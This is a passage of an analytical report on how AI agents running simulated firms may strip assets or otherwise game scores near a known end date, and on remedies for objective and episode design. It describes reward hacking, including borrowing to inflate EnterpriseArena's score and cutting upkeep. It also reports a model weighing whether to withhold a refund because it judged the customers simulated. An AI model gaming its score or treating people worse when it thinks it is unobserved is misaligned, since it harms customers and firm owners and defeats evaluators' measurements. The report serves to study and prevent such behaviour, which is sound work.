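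There is little evidence from real businesses so far. Yan and colleagues say that transfer to real firms is untested, and Petersson reports no cuts timed to a closing date, quarter-end or contract date. The radio stations he describes spent money almost as soon as it came in, partly on new songs, whereas an agent preparing to be scored on its cash at an end date would have kept it.

At the café, GPT-5.5 refused to give a free item to an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and offered publicity in return. Petersson suggests that the model's training to resist manipulation may explain the refusal, which could otherwise look like saving cash at the expense of goodwill. Nobody has shown that the publicity would have covered the cost of the item.

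Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café first and lost 6,000 over a few months (Petersson doesn't give the currency) before GPT-5.5 took over. A handover like this could show the condition in which an agent leaves a firm. But Gemini managed the café during its launch publicity, so comparing profits before and after the handover doesn't isolate either model's effect.

### When the model thinks its customers are simulated

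A language model may treat a simulated customer badly because it believes that no real person will be hurt. Petersson describes a case in which Anthropic's Fable model considered withholding a refund for a defective item for this reason. The same model might pay a customer it believed to be real. A model that reasons this way could refuse more refunds all year, and a tester who looked only at the last few weeks might mistake those refusals for stripping.

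Giving two copies of a firm different end dates helps, because both start with the same reasons to suspect a simulation. But few real firms have a fixed last day, so a nearby end date could itself strengthen the suspicion. The agent might then refuse refunds because it no longer believed the customers were real, even if it hadn't considered the later sales it would lose.

Andon Labs has a method that could reduce this problem. It copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's history, and continues the copy as a simulation. Petersson reports that agents in these copies show much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. When he asked an agent in a copy of the San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a real store. The model may still have detected the simulation despite that answer.

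The company has used these copies to study other behaviour. In a copied radio station, a listener asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. The team repeated the request 25 times for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

The same method could test for stripping. The tester could run copies of a shop, telling the agents in half of them that the owner will judge them on the bank balance in two months, and the agents in the other half that the owner will do it in two years. The shop would stay open in both cases. Differences in repairs, refunds and stock would show the effect of the date. But the agents would have to trade for two simulated months, and they might suspect a simulation well before the end.

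## What changes to the objective or the episode prevent stripping?

Stripping raises the agent's score because the objective values leftover assets at less than the firm would later earn from them. A designer can raise that value, or change how the episode ends so that later earnings count. Each remedy needs information the designer may lack, and each leaves the agent some way to raise its score without helping the firm. Most quantitative tests use robot tasks, so the business figures below are worked examples unless a source is cited.

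### Putting a price on what is left

The most direct remedy is to give non-cash assets a terminal value. If that value equals the continuation value, the agent never has a reason to stop upkeep, as shown earlier. The designer has to estimate the continuation value, and setting the terminal value too low does much less harm than setting it too high.

Take the earlier advertising example, in which $250 a day maintains $10,000 of goodwill that fades by 2.5% a day. Suppose the score credits s dollars for each dollar of goodwill left at the end. The agent then stops advertising n days before the end, where

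2(1 − z) + s z² = 1, with z = e^(−δn/2)

The first term is what the last dollar of advertising earns before the end date, and the second is the credit for the part of its effect that remains.

| Credit per $1 of goodwill | Days without advertising | Goodwill left | Loss to a firm that carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 55 | 25% | $1,370 |
| $0.50 | 43 | 34% | $700 |
| $0.90 | 22 | 58% | $110 |
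| $0.99 | 8 | 83% | $5 |
| $1.00 | 0 | 100% | $0 |
| Above $1.00 | 0 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

At 90 cents the agent still stops advertising for three weeks, but the firm loses only $110. The last few thousand dollars of goodwill were barely worth their cost, so the firm loses little by letting them fade and buying them back. (As before, slower rebuilding would make these losses larger.)

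If each dollar of goodwill earns more than $1.00 of credit, the agent profits by buying goodwill on the last day, so it spends all its cash on advertising. Inventory has the same problem. A leftover unit that costs $26 to replace is worth about $25.98 to a shop that opens the next day, because it saves a purchase but costs two cents to store. If the credit were $26.01, the agent would gain a cent on every extra unit and order as many as its cash and the rules allowed. A cap on full credit can prevent this by crediting $25.98 each for the first 160 units, the normal stock level in the earlier example, and $8 for each additional unit.

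The designer also has to measure anything that counts towards the score. A simulator records goodwill exactly, but a real shop would need a customer survey, and an agent could improve the results by sending vouchers to the people who answer it.

### A score built on recent revenue

Some scores use revenue as a rough measure of what a firm is worth. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, describe EnterpriseArena, a benchmark in which a language model acts as the finance chief of a consumer lender for 132 months. A firm whose cash falls below zero scores nothing. Otherwise,

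score = 5 × revenue in the last 12 months + final cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

Han and colleagues based the revenue multiple of five on typical valuations of financial technology companies. Such a multiple gives an agent reason to keep its customers, because losing them reduces revenue, but it also gives the agent reason to spend money to increase revenue.

Suppose a shop used this formula and sold 1,000 units of its $40 product in the last year, having bought them for $26 each. If the agent cut the price to $26, it would sell about 3,420 units, assuming the same elasticity of demand as in the clearance example. Revenue would rise from $40,000 to $89,000 and the $14,000 of profit would disappear, but the score would still rise by about $231,000. The agent would start the discount exactly 12 months before the end. It could also delay sales from the month before, since each $40 sale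 that moves into the last year adds $200 to the score.

Spending on service would be distorted in the same direction. At normal prices, each dollar of profit comes with $2.86 of revenue, so a dollar of profit earned in the last year adds about $15.30 to the score. The agent would keep paying for the service that returns $2 per dollar until the last two evenings, which is better than stopping 28 days early, but it would also pay for a service that returned seven cents per dollar.

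Including a multiple of profit in the score would remove the incentive to sell at cost, but it would make stripping more rewarding. If the score were five times the last year's profit plus final cash, every dollar of upkeep the agent cut would add $6 to the score. The cut-off for the $2 service would stay at 28 days, because its costs and returns would both be multiplied by six, but the gain from stopping would rise from $1,260 to about $7,560.

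Agents in EnterpriseArena can't set prices. Each month they can ask for new capital, close the books to get accurate accounts, or do nothing. They can raise their score by borrowing, because the formula counts borrowed cash but doesn't subtract the debt. Suppose an agent asks for a $10 million loan six months before the end. If the request succeeds, the lender supplies 70% to 100% of the amount, $8.5 million on average, and the money arrives within six months. At an illustrative interest rate of 8% a year, the interest before the end date would be at most about $0.3 million. The score would rise by at least $8.2 million on average, even though the firm would still owe $8.5 million. The simulator limits this tactic by making lenders less willing to lend once debt exceeds half of equity, and unwilling to lend at all once it reaches about 1.17 times equity.

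Cash dominates this score in the published results. Two finance professionals who ran the simulated company averaged $152.2 million, of which $136.7 million was final cash, so the revenue term contributed about a tenth. They had raised $207.1 million from investors and lenders. The pair built up cash aggressively in the first 20 months, and it carried the firm through a later downturn, so these figures aren't evidence of gaming. Most of the language models struggled to stay solvent, and Han and colleagues report that only 16% of the models' runs lasted the full 132 months.

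The loophole would matter more if developers optimised agents against the score. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses EnterpriseArena as one of seven benchmarks for a method that automatically rewrites an agent's written procedures. The method keeps a rewrite only if the agent performs at least as well as before on a separate set of test tasks. If performance were measured by the formula above, such a method would keep a rule to borrow before the end date as readily as one that improved the business.

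Subtracting debt from final cash would close this gap. The deduction should also cover unpaid supplier bills, refunds owed and deposits for undelivered goods. An agent would then gain nothing by delaying a payment from December to January, although it could still damage a supplier's trust.

### Training as if the firm carries on

Developers can train an agent on short episodes without teaching it that the firm closes when an episode ends. Pardo and colleagues' method, partial-episode bootstrapping, treats a time limit as a truncation, so the learning target keeps the estimated value of the next state unless the firm has actually closed. That estimate acts as a terminal value, which the agent learns from experience instead of receiving from the designer.

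Besides the long-hopping robot described earlier, Pardo and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent trained with this method reached far more targets than the standard agent. On the small grid, where the agent with a clock stood still when time was short, the new agent always headed for the goal worth 50, as a permanent owner would.

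For this to work, the agent shouldn't see the time remaining. If it did, it would have no experience from which to correct its estimate for the state with zero days left, because no step ever starts from that state.

The discount factor γ also has to suit the assets. Pardo and colleagues used 0.99 per step in these robot tests. If a step is one day, that is a discount rate of about 1% a day, and as shown earlier, an agent with that rate never buys the service that returns $1.25. A daily factor of about 0.9997, or roughly 10% a year, would avoid this.

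The estimates of continuation value are the weakest part. Suppose the simulator always starts with a healthy shop, so the agent has little experience of neglected ones. In the earlier grocery example, stripping brought in $1,400 of cash and reduced continuation value by $2,500. If the agent estimates the reduction at only $1,000, stripping appears to gain $400, and training will encourage it. The mistake can persist because the episode ends as soon as the shop reaches the neglected state, so the agent never sees how the shop would have done in January.

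Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for this reason. If some episodes began with bare shelves, a worn freezer and annoyed customers, the agent would learn how little such a shop earns. They also note that the method works for any early cut-off that isn't a real end, so a developer could stop episodes at irregular times without teaching the agent that the firm had closed.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Financial Index Tracking*, Peng, Gong and He (2024) trained an agent to run a fund that follows a share index. They had only one historical record of prices, so they cut it into training episodes of a few months with random starting dates. Because the fund would continue after each episode, they estimated the value of the last state instead of setting it to zero. The agent followed three indices more closely than a benchmark method over 17 years of test data. The benchmark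 was a different kind of method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the last-state estimate contributed.

This remedy corrects the learning target during training, so it does not apply to a language model that reads a scoring rule for the first time. In that case, a designer would have to change the rule itself.

### Running past the end date

A simulator can also measure what the leftover assets are worth. As in the test from the previous section, a fixed caretaker policy runs the firm for another L days after the agent's last day, but now the profits from those days count towards the agent's score.

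The length of the extra period determines which assets it protects. A dollar of service that the agent buys with n days left now has n + L days to pay for itself, so the cut-off moves L days later. With a 30-day tail, the agent pays for the service that returns $2 until its last evening, because that service needs only 28 days. It stops the service that returns $1.25 with 34 days left instead of 64. To remove a run-down completely, the tail has to be at least as long as the run-down phase it is meant to prevent:

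| Investment | Shortest tail that protects it to the last day |
|---|---|
| Service that returns $2 per dollar | 28 days |
| Service that returns $1.25 per dollar | 64 days |
| 90-day research project that then needs 90 days to repay | Just over 180 days |
| *CEO Arena*'s slowest research project, at an invented $400 a day | About 338 days |

The change in the last row would lengthen a 500-day run by two-thirds. A rule-based caretaker would run the extra days without using any language model tokens. If the agent ran them, it would strip the firm at the new end date.

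An agent can exploit a caretaker by preparing the firm to suit that particular caretaker. If the caretaker were the rule-based firm that Yan and colleagues built, the agent would have most reason to build goodwill in the one customer group to which that firm advertises. The agent could also delay the harm until after the tail, for example by signing customers to expensive contracts that they can't cancel before then.

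The owner can also give the agent a longer horizon and ignore the last part of the run. An owner who wants a healthy shop on day 365 could set a horizon of 430 days and take over on day 365, when the agent would still be paying for both kinds of service. This works because of the turnpike property, by which the middle of a long plan resembles the policy of a permanent owner. The agent must expect to continue past day 365, however. If developers choose between agents by their profit on day 365, they select for whatever raises profit by that date, and day 365 becomes the end date again.

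### A random or undisclosed end

If the agent doesn't know which day is the last, it can't time a run-down exactly. Suppose the run stops after each day with a constant probability h. Cash received on day t counts only if the run has survived the t − 1 days before it, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1). The expected score is therefore

c₁ + (1 − h)c₂ + (1 − h)²c₃ + …

If scoring stops with probability h each day, the agent's expected score is the same as if it ran forever and discounted by γ = 1 − h per day. The agent can't predict the remaining time from the time already played, so the best action for a given state of the shop is the same every evening. This removes the cut-off, but scoring may still stop before a slow investment pays back.

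To the agent, a dollar of spending whose effect fades at rate d per day is worth its lifetime return R multiplied by d(1 − h)/(d + h − dh). The table shows how large R must be before the agent will spend the dollar. A permanent owner who doesn't discount would spend it for any R above $1.

| Kind of spending | Average run of 100 days | Average run of 365 days | Average run of 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
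| Service or advertising (fades 2.5% a day) | $1.40 | $1.11 | $1.04 |
| Knowledge (fades 0.045% a day) | $23.45 | $7.11 | $3.22 |

With a fixed one-year horizon, the agent buys a service that returns $1.10 per dollar spent, but stops buying it about 95 days before the end. If the end is random and the average length is still one year, the expected return falls to 99 cents, so the agent never buys the service. A random end therefore keeps the agent buying the better services in December, but makes it neglect the marginal ones all year. It neglects research most, because the returns from research arrive over years.

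Banerjee's analysis of a two-player contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, finds the same contrast. The players' best strategies depend on both time and relative position when they know how long the contest will last, but only on relative position when it can stop at any moment. The motivating example is the American announcement in 2009 of a date for starting to withdraw troops from Afghanistan. Taliban attacks rose after the announcement, then declined as the date approached. A firm in a simulator usually faces customers and several rivals instead of a single opponent, so the two cases agree on the effect of timing but not on the particular strategies.

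A constant chance of stopping makes scores noisy because run lengths vary widely. If runs average 365 days, about 8% end within the first 30 days and about 13% last more than two years. Researchers who want the same incentive without the noise can discount the rewards directly, or give every agent the same set of randomly drawn end dates.

Ending the run on a random date within a known window helps less. If the run is equally likely to stop on any day from 401 to 500, the chance that the current day is the last rises as the window runs out, so the agent stops the $2 service after day 436. On average it neglects the service for about 21 evenings, compared with 28 when it knows the date. Keeping a fixed date secret protects the firm only until the agent guesses it. An agent trained on many episodes of equal length can learn when they end, and a language model told that it is running a shop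 "for the year" can work out the date.

### Minimum conditions at the end

A designer can require the firm to end the episode with a minimum amount of stock, a working freezer, or a set share of calls answered on time, and penalise the agent if it doesn't. If the penalty is large enough, the asset's shadow price on the last day is no longer zero, because falling one unit short would trigger the penalty.

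The agent will usually finish exactly at the minimum. If the score in the advertising example required at least $8,000 of goodwill, the agent would stop advertising nine days before the end and let goodwill fall from $10,000 to that level. The designer therefore has to know how much of the asset a continuing firm should hold, but not what each unit is worth.

Simple measures are cheap to satisfy. An agent required only to hold 300 units, the total that *CEO Arena*'s rule-based firm aims for, could buy the cheapest product alone for $7,800 instead of paying $12,950 for that firm's mix. A requirement for each product would prevent that. If response time is measured on a single day, the agent could hire temporary staff for that day. Using an average over the last few months or inspecting on a random date would make this harder.

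A list of requirements also protects only the assets it covers. If it covers stock and equipment, the agent still cancels training and research, as it would have without the list. It may cut unlisted assets further when the listed ones need the same cash or staff. For example, the agent might meet a target for answering calls by moving the employee who keeps the maintenance records to the telephones, and the records would then deteriorate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee faced the same kind of trade-off when commission on output drew her away from looking after an asset.

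### Selling the firm to a successor

A real owner with a fixed retirement date often looks after a business because someone will buy it. In 1990 the economist David Kreps described how the prospect of a sale can protect a firm's reputation even if no owner stays for long. Customers trust the firm's name as long as nobody has abused it. Each owner buys the name, trades under it for a while and sells it to the next owner. An abused name is worth nothing, so an owner treats customers honestly if the sale price exceeds what the owner could gain by cheating them.

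Suppose an agent could gain $5,000 by taking deposits for January deliveries that it doesn't intend to make, and the shop's name would otherwise sell for $8,000. If the buyer is certain to find out, cheating costs the agent $3,000 overall. If the buyer has a 50% chance of finding out before the sale, the expected fall in price is $4,000, so the agent expects to gain $1,000 by cheating. To deter cheating, the chance of discovery has to be at least 62.5%, which is the gain divided by the price.

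Many of the assets described as most exposed are hard for a buyer to inspect. Suppose a sound shop is worth $10,000 and a stripped one $4,000, and buyers who can't tell them apart expect equal numbers of each. They will offer about $7,000 for either. An agent that pays for upkeep then gets the same price as one that doesn't, so the sale gives it no reason to maintain the shop.

Steven Tadelis modelled the trade in firms' names in 1999, assuming that customers don't notice when a firm changes hands. In his model, some less capable owners also buy good names, because they can profit from a reputation that someone else built. A high price for a name therefore doesn't guarantee that the next manager will look after it.

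In a simulator, the designer could auction each firm to another agent and add the price to the seller's score. The buyer would need access to the accounts, machines and customer complaints, and enough time as owner to earn back the price. The chain of sales also can't have a known last owner. That owner would have no reason to protect the firm's reputation, so customers wouldn't trust the firm, and the previous owner would get nothing for the reputation when selling. By backward induction, customers wouldn't trust the firm under any earlier owner either. Ending the chain at random avoids this, provided another sale is likely enough.

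### What designers of student business games have tried

Business schools faced this problem with human players long before researchers had language models run simulated firms. A typical course has teams run competing companies for a set number of rounds and grades them on the results, so no team is affected by what happens to its company afterwards.

Capsim's *Is it okay to "end game" to make our performance measures look better?* gives students two opposing views. One is that the team looks after a continuing business for its owners and should hand it back in good health. The other is that real managers also prepare for dates when they will be judged, so doing it well is a skill worth practising. Capsim tells students to ask their instructor which view applies. A similarly simple remedy for language models is to state in the instructions whether the firm will carry on and whether its condition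 matters.

Capsim also limits how far a team can raise its final share price through dividends. In its Capstone game, a dividend larger than the year's earnings per share brings no additional benefit to that price. A team could still save money by cutting research.

A broader fix is to grade more than the final profit. Capsim's *Industry Scoring* describes a scorecard that rates every round and includes what the company calls "prerequisites to profitability". If a course averaged eight rounds equally, stripping assets in the last round could affect only an eighth of the grade. Measures of those prerequisites can also fall as soon as a team cuts spending on them, before profit falls. But the scorecard can protect only the assets it measures, and a team in the last round still has no later score to lose.

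Some designers have misled players about the game's length. In experiments published in 1989, John Sterman used the beer distribution game, in which each player manages one stage of a supply chain. He told players to expect 50 weeks but stopped after 36, so that they wouldn't adjust their orders for the end. A student who has heard of this can allow for an early stop, and so could a language model whose training data included descriptions of the experiment.

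### Matching the remedy to the asset

An owner can combine these remedies in one score that credits stock, subtracts debts and includes profits from a period under a caretaker. The credits then have to leave out whatever the caretaker's profits already reflect, or the score will count the same goods twice. The choices in the table follow from the worked examples and from how easily someone can measure each asset. No published experiment has compared them.

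| Asset | Remedy that suits it | What the designer needs | How an agent could still game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Credit just below purchase cost, up to a normal stock level | Current costs and a target for each product | Holding goods that no longer sell |
| Equipment | Credit for resale value, or a minimum condition | An independent inspection | Repairing only what the inspector checks |
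| Research in progress | Caretaker period longer than the project and its payback time | A simulator that can keep running | Choosing projects that suit the caretaker |
| Brand awareness | Credit slightly below the cost of rebuilding it, or a caretaker period of two to three months | A reliable measure of awareness | Giveaways timed to raise the measure |
| Customer loyalty | Caretaker period that includes the next renewal date | Records of cancellations and repeat sales | Contracts that delay cancellations further |
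| Promises to customers | Deduction for refunds owed and undelivered goods | A complete list of obligations | Leaving promises out of the records |
| Supplier trust | Deduction for unpaid bills, plus a caretaker period | Records of payments and supplier terms | Agreeing to worse terms that start later |
| Staff skill and documentation | Training as if the firm carries on | Practice in neglected firms as well as healthy ones | Neglect that the value estimate misses |
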